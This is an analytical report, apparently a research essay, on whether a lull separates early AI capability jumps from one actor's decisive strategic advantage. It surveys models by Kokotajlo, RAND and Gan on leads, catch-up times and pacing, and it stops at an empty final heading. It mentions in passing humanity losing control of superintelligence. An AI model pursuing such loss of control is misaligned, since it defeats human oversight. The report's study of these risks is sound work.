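# Will there be a lull between early AI capability jumps and a decisive advantage?

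## What the question asks

Companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, the best models, most of the research and most of the computing hardware are in the United States and China. The contest between companies is therefore also, to some degree, a contest between two states.

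Suppose one company builds an AI system clearly ahead of all others. It writes software that rival systems cannot, and it speeds up the company's own research. What happens over the next months or years? Rivals may match the system within months. The company may use it to build a better successor, and then another, until nobody can catch up. Or the company may stay ahead for years but gain little power over other states, because they keep their armies, their nuclear weapons and their own policies.

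The question is whether to expect a lull between the first jumps in AI capability and one actor's decisive advantage, how long the lull might last, and whether the actor in front (the leader) can safely slow down during it. The leader's nearest rival is the follower. Either may be a company or a state, and the distinction matters because an American company could be weeks ahead of its nearest American rival while the United States is many months ahead of China.

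### What would count as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a "level of technological and other advantages" large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", a much higher bar than winning a war. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, the bar also depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

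Advocates of an American race to advanced AI seldom use Bostrom's term. Mateusz, writing at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, collected the phrases they use instead and treats them all as equivalent to Bostrom's concept. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage". Amodei's phrase looks weaker than Bostrom's concept, since one state can have robust military superiority over another and still fail to get its way.

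Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by what its holder could do, whether or not it wants to. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on when an economic lead in AI becomes self-reinforcing, likewise separates the capacity for dominance from the political intent to exercise it. Here, *lull* means a period after an early capability jump in which nobody holds a decisive strategic advantage. The lull therefore ends once a leader has such an advantage, even if the leader declines to use it and nothing visible happens. A leader can prolong the lull by stopping short of building the systems that would provide the advantage.

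AI may improve quickly throughout a lull, and the lull need not be calm. Mateusz describes one version in which two states make steady and roughly equal progress, neither dares to strike, and they compete through proxy wars and displays of force, as in the Cold War.

### Why a lull might happen

One possible cause of a lull is that rivals catch up. A follower advances through *diffusion*, which is what it gains from the leader's work by publication, imitation, hiring, open models, theft, or distillation (training one model on the answers of another), and through its *own research*, which is the progress it would make with nothing to copy. If the two together produce faster progress than the leader's, the gap closes, even though the leader is working as fast as it can and would have used its advantage had it lasted. An observer would see the follower's systems match the leader's after shorter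 and shorter delays, and the follower might take the lead.

Alternatively, the lead may last without anyone being able to turn it into dominance. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which a far stronger state failed to secure the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is the weakest of these examples, because the invasion did remove the government, though the United States struggled to control what came afterwards. Dominating a nuclear power is harder. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 is an obvious historical test of how much a lead in weapons alone can achieve. If this is the cause of the lull, capability tests would show a gap that stays wide or grows, while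 the follower's government keeps refusing the leader's demands.

The leader may also hold back, meaning that it develops or deploys less than it could. One form of this is *pacing*, which means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, without necessarily stopping. The word spread in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, takes "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when AIs above a set level of capability come into existence in a given jurisdiction. Daniel Eth, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto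 the car. The signs of holding back would be inside the leader's own organisation. It would move chips from capability research to other work, leave finished systems unreleased, and speed up again quickly once it changed its mind.

Any of these can happen without the others, but they can produce some of the same evidence. A gap may shrink because the follower sped up or because the leader slowed down, and an observer needs to know the leader's own rate of progress to tell which. A leader that never attempts domination may be unable to dominate, or may have chosen not to build the means. The causes also reinforce one another. A leader that holds back gives its followers time to catch up, and a leader that finds it cannot use its lead has less reason to hurry.

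### Three measures of a lead

Whether a follower is catching up depends on what one measures. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of agreements to pause AI, keeps apart three quantities that the phrase "six months ahead" runs together:

- The *capability gap* is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's, on some stated scale.
- The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.
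- The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today.

Gan's scale runs from 0, for an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader is at 0 on 1 July and the follower is where the leader was on 1 January, the calendar lag is six months and the capability gap is about 0.06. If the leader then stops, when the follower catches up depends on where the follower's progress comes from.

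| Follower's situation on 1 July | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies most of what it knows | 81% | 12.0 months | 1 July of the next year |
| Copies less, does more research of its own | 41% | 7.6 months | mid-February |
| Copies nothing, has less computing power than the leader | 0% | 6.0 months | 1 January |
| Copies nothing, has as much computing power as the leader | 0% | 4.4 months | mid-November |

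In the top row, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy and the follower has to close the rest with its own weak research, so it needs twelve months to make up a six-month lag. The follower in the third row has the research capacity that the leader had in January, so it repeats the leader's last six months of progress in six months. If it had the leader's present stock of chips, which is larger than the January stock, it would make the same progress in less than six months.

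These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for any real country. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the rate of diffusion to them. The order of the rows is more reliable than the number of months, but both depend on the assumption that copying gets slower near the frontier.

A constant lag in time does not mean a constant gap in capability either. On Gan's path, a leader at full speed needs about fifteen months for the first half of the scale and three for the second. A follower that stays exactly six months behind trails by 0.06 at the start, but when the leader reaches 1 in month 18, Gan's formula puts the follower at about 0.3, a gap of about 0.7. Real comparisons are further complicated because, as scaling01 notes, capabilities differ by domain, so a model can match another at coding and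 still be worse elsewhere.

### The two expectations

Some people expect an early lead to grow until nobody can challenge it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its proponents hold that once AI systems do most AI research, whoever has the best systems will improve them fastest, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The paper quotes Aschenbrenner, who thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. It also quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. The deck was written to raise money, so its prediction deserves some skepticism, but it names dates and can be tested against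 measurements.

The doctrine also requires the leader to turn better AI into weapons and defences that neutralise its opponents cheaply, a step its critics contest separately. Someone who is convinced that leads widen can therefore still expect a lull if they think building the factories, running military trials and defeating nuclear deterrence will take years.

The opposite view is that leads in AI will erode, as they have in most technologies. Rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, and Sytsma writes that on this view the main uncertainty is how fast they converge. According to an essay in Lawfare, knowledge is extraordinarily hard to contain once discovered, and a leader's acceleration in AI has often helped its competitors catch up faster. Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to military power. If AI improves military power gradually, other states can run their own projects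 and keep rough parity. They can also interfere if they see a decisive advantage coming.

Much of this dispute is about whether past technologies are a guide to AI. People who expect the lead to widen can accept every historical case of a follower catching up and still reply that no earlier technology did its own research. People who expect the lead to shrink can answer that the follower will also have AI researchers, and can learn from the leader's results. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions. Some showed convergence, while in others modest leads compounded into extreme economic dominance. Neither argument settles the dispute on its own, because we still need to know which set of conditions holds, and when.

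Two other views in the survey by Amadori and colleagues change the question. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but never yields military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others, so the lull never ends. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), so it matters very little which country was ahead.

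### What depends on the answer

A lull would give the leader time for safety work. If its follower needs twelve months to catch up, the leader can use some of that time to test its systems and learn to control them, and still be ahead. A four-month lead leaves much less room for this. Katzke and Futerman also note that a state would gain a decisive military advantage from AI only if AI capabilities grew extremely fast, and that the risk of losing control is, in theory, highest when growth is fast. If they are right, the lull would be shortest when safety researchers most need the time.

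Agreements depend on the same quantity. An agreement to pause has to withstand a *breakout*, a secret advance by one party. The *response window* is the time a country has to answer a breakout before it loses its position. For a leader facing a breakout by the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the follower's catch-up time, less the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Inspectors who take three months to find a hidden project are fast enough if the window is ten months, but too slow if it is two. Expecting a short window can itself prevent an agreement, since states in Katzke and Futerman's account prefer mutual restraint to a race but will race if they believe the other side will. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends both extending the US lead to gain time and building the technology to verify restraint.

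The temptation to race comes from the belief that a brief lead can become permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead and have "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition. The belief that a lead can become permanent gives the leader a reason to press on and, as Katzke and Futerman warn, gives a follower a reason to sabotage or even attack the leader's project before it is complete.

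Racing and pausing can both be mistakes. A state that races for an advantage that never becomes decisive may end up, as Mateusz fears, in an armed standoff that leaves both sides worse off. A leader that pauses just as its lead would have begun to compound may lose it. According to Fudan University's account of an Anthropic report, the company reasons that a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, so a pause has to be joint and verified. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. How far it holds depends on the length of the pause and on the catch-up time, which in Gan's main scenario is twice the lag.

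Theory can identify the conditions under which leads widen, but it cannot establish that those conditions hold. Formal models produce estimates in months that are only as good as their assumptions. The history of technology offers real outcomes, all from technologies that did not improve themselves. Measurements can show how much time separates released systems, but they miss unreleased ones and do not measure power. How AI developers behaved in 2026 is evidence of whether leaders will hold back at all, though none of them yet had world domination within reach. War games show how people playing officials choose under pressure, but not whether the weapons in the scenario would work.

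## Theory on whether a lead widens or closes

### A decisive lead from gradual progress

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improves gradually, across many companies that trade with and steal from one another. Some people who expect this kind of progress doubt that anyone could gain such an advantage. They argue that no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined, and that weaker rivals could band together against the strongest. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, started from a prediction by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that world, he put the chance at 30% or more that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it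 chose to.

Kokotajlo first asked how long a lead would have to be. He imagined rating states at war as Elo ratings do chess players, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have outranked the entire world of 30 years earlier by 400 points or more. His example is the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in future. This is a conjecture. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and nobody has seen what a state could do with a 30-year lead over all the other great powers, because no state has ever had one.

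He then described how a project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. In his toy model, each project either publishes its discoveries for everyone to use or hoards them for itself. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use more discoveries than any rival, although its rivals together make far more. If access to more discoveries also speeds up research, that project's advantage grows even faster.

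Hoarding requires secrecy and money. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research sped up enormously, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a project for about five years. DeepMind, an AI company that had never made a profit, was then costing its parent about a billion dollars a year. A three-year lead built up this way would be equivalent to 30 to 300 years of the Industrial Revolution.

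Kokotajlo's more cautious scenario contains an arithmetic error. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

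### The flaw in the argument

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error, which he believed his critics had missed. He had confused a lead in discoveries (the capability gap, in this report's terms) with a lead in time (the calendar lag). If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many hoarded discoveries to stay a year ahead.

He compared two projects that keep all their progress to themselves to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the lag stays at three seconds. When both projects get most of their progress from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lag shrinks.

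Suppose a leader gains ten discoveries a month, nine from published work and one of its own that it keeps secret. A follower that has only the published work is 60 discoveries behind, which is a lag of six months at the leader's pace. If all research then speeds up tenfold, the leader gains 100 discoveries a month and keeps ten of them secret. After a year it is 180 discoveries ahead, three times the original gap. But it now gains 180 discoveries in 1.8 months, so the calendar lag has fallen from six months to 1.8.

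Kokotajlo originally assumed that a leader with a three-year lead could keep it. He later thought that keeping such a lead through a general acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He withdrew the original argument, but still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage if someone had it. He also guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably be far enough ahead.

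One reader asked whether power depends on the lead in discoveries rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. In the example above, the leader ends the year with three times as many private discoveries as it had before. If power depends on these discoveries, the leader has become more dangerous. But it has less than two months to turn them into weapons before the follower has the same knowledge, and factories may not have sped up tenfold as research did.

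### Who shares in the acceleration

A leader six months ahead of a follower might reach a threshold, perhaps the point at which AI systems take over its research, and from then on progress ten times as fast. If the follower gets no benefit until it reaches the same threshold on its own, it arrives six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 60 months at the old speed, so the gap in progress is ten times as large, although the lag is still six months.

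If the leader and the follower speed up on the same day, the follower stays behind by what used to be six months of progress, which it can now cover in 0.6 months. A follower that gets half the benefit, perhaps by renting the leader's systems, ends up in between.

| Follower's speed after the leader crosses the threshold | Follower crosses the threshold | Gap at that point, in months of old-speed progress | Calendar lag at that point |
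|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Month 6 | 60 | 6 months |
| 5 times the old speed | Month 1.2 | 12 | 1.2 months |
| 10 times the old speed | Month 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 months |

The leader's technology is the same in every row. Two people who agree on how much AI will speed up research can still disagree about whether the lead will widen if they have different views on how soon the follower will get the same help.

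Christiano thought that commercial pressure would force a leader to share its inventions. He argued that AI progress depends less on a few brilliant people than on things money can buy, such as computing power, energy and data. A company that keeps its inventions to itself earns less than companies that sell theirs, so it can buy less of these inputs. To own more computing power than all its rivals combined, it would already need a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano said that anything that large would be a coalition of states rather than a project.

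Kokotajlo partly agreed, conceding that in an economy growing that fast, an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. He suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the boom and spending the revenue on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. By the end, they disagreed mainly about companies.

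A company might also sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works. Google makes money from its search engine while keeping the algorithms secret, and an AI company can sell answers without releasing the model. This is a good reply to Christiano, although distillation weakens it.

Readers also disagreed about how quickly a follower could learn to use stolen technology. During the Industrial Revolution, a thief had decades to learn how to use a stolen design. One reader doubted that a follower with the leader's source code could learn to use it equally well in 0.3 years. Another expected the learning to speed up along with everything else.

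### When AI improves AI

The tenfold example has a single burst of acceleration. In a software feedback loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI systems on the same chips, and those systems do still more research. This loop can start without new factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in AI development in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, and describe this one as the classic route to an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid increase in capabilities once AI can design better AI.

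Diminishing returns determine whether software progress speeds up or slows down once AI systems do the research. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of software efficiency takes more work. But AI systems that run twice as efficiently can do twice as much research on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, because the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, and takes longer if *r* is below 1.

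The table below applies this rule to a leader whose first doubling takes six months and a follower that starts the same process six months later. Both have a fixed stock of chips, AI does all the research, and the follower copies nothing from the leader.

| *r* | Length of the leader's first three doublings | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's, month 6 | Same, month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
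| 0.5 | 6, 12 and 24 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3 months | 2 times | 7.4 times |

The calendar lag is six months in every row. In the top row, the follower gets closer without stealing anything because the leader runs into harder problems first. The growth in the bottom row cannot continue for long, since the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months and real software would reach some limit before then.

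Nobody knows where that limit is. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* bases its estimate on interviews about how much more efficient than the human brain AI might become. Its author calls the results especially speculative and agrees that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range it simulates, which should put more weight on very dramatic explosions. A low limit would favour the follower, who could catch up once the leader ran out of improvements.

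Computing power is another constraint, because researchers have to test their ideas and large tests occupy many chips. If ten times as many AI researchers compete for the same chips, research will not go ten times as fast. Better software eases the shortage by letting the same chips run more tests of a given size, but a severe enough shortage would move the outcome from the bottom row of the table to the top one. According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents of an early decisive lead reply that AI would also speed up the design and production of chips. That would take longer. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for semiconductor plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres.

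The dominance doctrine's claim that even a small lead becomes insurmountable depends on this feedback loop. According to Amadori and colleagues, the doctrine's proponents expect the leader to develop weapons including drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and defences against nuclear missiles. The leader could then use threats or an attack to stop every other AI programme and make its position permanent. Some proponents hope instead that a coalition of democracies will get so far ahead that its adversaries accept a non-proliferation agreement. All of them assume that the leader can control a superintelligence.

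The claim about small leads is too strong. With *r* at 1 or below, a leader whose AI does all the research does not pull away even from a follower that copies nothing. With *r* above 1, the claim holds only if the follower lacks access to the leader's systems, because a follower that can rent or steal them will speed up too.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A whole economy might go through a similar process. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, labels it speculative and tentative.

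The relative size of economies is fairly stable at present. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. But if AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up. An essay from Forethought models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, k is a constant and t is time in years. If k is 0.04, economies that start with outputs of 2 and 1 initially grow at 8% and 4% a year. After ten years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger economy's lead has grown from twofold to sixfold. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

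A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks the United States might pass one half alone through its lead in AI, and notes that together with its allies it already has more than half.

Breaking off trade would hurt, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. Forethought considers a rupture that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader might accept that if its economy were about to start doubling every year or faster, because it would recover quickly and keep the dominant position. But members of the winning bloc would have a reason to hesitate, since they could be shut out later themselves. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can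 later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a strong national government could prevent this.

The essay concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

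### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma combined feedback from AI research and from the wider economy in one model. A *decisive economic advantage*, in his definition, exists when a lead reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance through its own policies in any useful time. It does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone. There are two blocs, and the model tracks three gaps between them:

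- x, the gap in capability, meaning how good each bloc's AI systems are
- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses them
- h, the gap in hardware, meaning the computing infrastructure available to run them

There is also an income gap, y. All four are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means parity and an income gap of 4.6 means that the leader is 100 times as rich. With some of Sytsma's symbols simplified, the gaps change each year as follows:

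- Change in x = φ + a·x + β·min(z, h)
- Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + b·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Change in h = ψ + μ·y + c·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The coefficients a, b and c describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. A negative value means the follower catches up through imitation and investment. With a at −0.14, for instance, the capability gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive a means better AI helps the leader build better AI, as in the software feedback loop.

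The remaining coefficients link the gaps to one another. Using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). A shortage of hardware holds deployment back (τ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Income depends on capability, deployment and ordinary capital, with capital weighted at 0.3. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is x + z. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but, when hardware is plentiful, doesn't affect whether the lead compounds.

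A lead can compound in three ways. The first is an intelligence explosion, where a is positive. Sytsma calls the second a development flywheel, where wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use. With plentiful hardware, this happens when β × ρ is greater than a × b, even if a and b are both negative. The third is a hardware moat, where chips are scarce and the leader uses its extra income to buy more of them. With fast investment, this happens when β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ).

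Sytsma illustrates these conditions with example cases. In his "scaling wall" case, a and b are both −0.25, so a × b is 0.0625. Learning from use is very weak (β × ρ is only 0.005), and the lead fades. In his "stable gap" case, a, b and c are all −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. Here β × ρ is 0.08 and a × b is 0.0225, so the lead would compound if hardware were plentiful. But hardware is scarce, and with μ at 0.05 the third condition compares 0.01 with 0.015 and narrowly fails, so the chip shortage keeps the lead within bounds. With much stronger learning and more reinvestment, the leader would buy its way out of the shortage and pull away.

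Sytsma then drew the coefficients at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 competitions over 20 years. The lead faded in only about 20% to 24% of them, whatever the length of the head start. The leader became at least 100 times as rich in 39% of the runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% of those with a 24-month head start and fast investment. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, *a* was positive. Another 80 runs reached that gap through the hardware moat and only two through the development flywheel, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware.

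These percentages are weak evidence of how likely dominance is, because they depend mostly on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the draws were positive, and over the ranges he used, the lead always compounds when *a* is positive.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also poorly supported. Sytsma started from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others imitate it. The last assumption is a guess about who shares in the acceleration, which is the question in dispute. The calculation also gives a constant difference in growth rates, but the equation multiplies a by the existing gap, so the two agree only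 when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the equation makes the lead grow faster than the estimate justifies.

The timing is more useful for judging a lull. Runs that reached a hundredfold income gap took about ten years on average with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one, although Sytsma notes that some runs with an explosion took as little as three. Many leads grew very slowly. In runs where the lead was growing but never reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A follower in that position would have lost little ground in two decades, even though under the model's equations it was on course to lose permanently.

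Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and hampers its research. At its strongest, it succeeded in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the runs with one. Limiting the leader's access to foreign markets worked much less well. Starting earlier helped in most cases, but at that stage a follower may be unable to tell a temporary lead from a permanent one.

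The model leaves out alliances, third countries and war. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. It also treats the coefficients as fixed, so a follower a hundred times poorer than the leader imitates at the same proportional rate as one that has almost caught up. As Sytsma acknowledges, catching up may get easier as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. If so, fewer leads would compound, and those that did would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

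### The case for erosion

Leads have usually eroded because inventing is harder than copying. The leader has to try many approaches that fail before finding one that works, while the follower can copy the one that works. Forethought points to Japan and China, which grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies. If diminishing returns also slow the leader down, a follower can close the gap with a modest research effort of its own.

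In AI, even learning that something is possible can help a rival. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to reproduce, because a graph in it showed how performance improved as the model did more computation per answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also copy physical products, such as robots, by buying them and taking them apart. Preventing all this would be hard even for a government, and American companies would lose sales to one another if they held back.

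Forethought adds that much of the new technology would be physically outside the leading country. AI that can design a factory is most valuable to people who have workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to advise, say, German manufacturers. The manufacturers would build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there.

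DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about economic power than about AI models. Sytsma points out that a follower can match the leader's best model and still have far fewer data centres and far less AI in use across its economy, so a lead in hardware can grow while the models converge. He adds that this could favour China, which has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale.

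Theft may also become harder once AI does the research. A reader discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that no human employees would then know the important secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit or impersonate. A leader further into an intelligence explosion would also be better at stopping cyberattacks. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

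That protection would arrive only after AI had replaced the staff. Until then people would still know the secrets, and a theft near the threshold could help a follower a great deal. In the tenfold example, a follower that stole the leader's entire system a month after the threshold would draw level that day, however far behind it had been. But if research speed depended on chips and the follower had half as many, it would then fall behind again, each month losing five months of progress at the old speed, compared with nine if it had stolen nothing.

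## Formal models of a leader that stops or holds back

In the theories above, the leader works as fast as it can. A leader that stops or slows down starts to use up its lead. Economists and political scientists have modelled how long the lead would last and when it makes sense to use it up. In their models, holding back ranges from halting research to keeping a finished weapon out of service.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

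Gan's model starts with a leader that stops completely when the capability gap is G. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount R of the gap, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap. The follower therefore starts at a speed of R + δG and slows towards R.

After t months the remaining gap is (G + R/δ)e^(−δt) − R/δ. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

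T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / R

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader's work.

The calendar lag is shorter than the catch-up time. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at the leader's speed, R + δG, so its lag was G / (R + δG) months. At that speed it would close the gap in the same time, but it slows as the gap closes because diffusion weakens. The ratio of catch-up time to lag is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which is 1 for a follower that copies nothing and grows without limit as the share of copying rises.

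Gan's lag of six months and catch-up time of twelve give a ratio of 2 and a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, and δ is about 13% a month. The table shows this follower's progress starting 100 units behind the leader.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Closed by diffusion, per month | Closed by own research, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
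| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In Gan's full model, where computing power keeps growing and better AI speeds up research, δ is 10.6% a month.

The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and its range for the lag was four to eight months. With a twelve-month catch-up time, the follower doesn't have to do 94% of the research it needs if the lag is four months, or 58% if the lag is eight months.

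The assumption that copying slows near the frontier is plausible for know-how, since a follower picks up the easy lessons first, but less plausible for a finished model, which a thief can steal all at once. A follower that copied at a steady pace until it caught up would need only six months, so this assumption accounts for half of the leader's twelve months.

### Slowing down without stopping

Suppose the leader moves at a steady speed v. Each month the gap grows by v and shrinks by R + δG. If v is at least R, the gap settles at (v − R)/δ and the follower never overtakes. If v is below R, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its goal first. Copying can bring the follower level with the leader but not past it, so the follower can overtake only through its own research.

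A leader can stay ahead and still lose most of its time to respond. In the example above, a leader that halves its speed stays ahead indefinitely, but the catch-up time gradually falls from twelve months to about seven. At a quarter of full speed, it falls to about a month and a half.

Gan translates the rule into shares of computing power. A leader at full speed devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research. In the full model, it could cut this share to about 0.86% and never lose the lead. If it cut the share to 0.5% and spent another 25% on safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. A leader that cares only about finishing first could cut the share to 0.85%. It would then need 47 months to get through a stretch that takes 18 months at full speed, and the follower would catch up just as the leader finished.

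The 0.86% looks very low because the calibration makes the follower's own research so slow. At the same capability and date, that research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader could reach 13% of its speed with 1.7% of its research computing, and 1.7% of 50% is 0.86%. The leader only has to match the follower's independent research effort, which the calibration puts at less than a fiftieth of the leader's. This is hard to believe if the follower is China, which scaling01 counts as one of the two countries doing most AI research.

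Gan also describes followers that are six months behind but do more of their own research. Applying his formula to them gives much higher minimums.

| Catch-up time | Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's research computing | Lowest research share that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 months | 1.7% | 0.86% |
| 9.1 months | about 8% | about 4% |
| 7.6 months | about 18% | about 9% |
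| 6.0 months | 50% | 25% |
| 4.4 months | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row the leader cannot slow down at all without eventually losing its place, if both programmes continue long enough.

The minimum also depends on other inputs. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months, refitting the model to a lag of four months lowers the minimum to roughly 0.1%, and a lag of eight months raises it to roughly 3%. If research speed rose in proportion to computing power and nothing else changed, the minimum would be about 6.5%. Doubling the length of the full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months hardly changes the minimum. The result that the follower overtakes after 20 months is just as sensitive to the inputs. With a four-month lag, a leader at 0.5% would be above the minimum and the follower would never overtake, while a follower with more research of its own would overtake sooner. The rule about matching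 the follower's own research is much less sensitive to the inputs than any of these percentages.

A leader can also be overtaken and still win. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower works at full speed and passes it. The leader then restarts with all the computing power it has accumulated and reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. It can catch up because the follower, once in front, has nobody to copy and does its own research slowly. This result again depends on a weak follower, and on a leader that keeps buying chips for three years while its models do not improve. It would offer little reassurance if the follower could use its temporary lead to attack.

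### Whether the delay makes anyone safer

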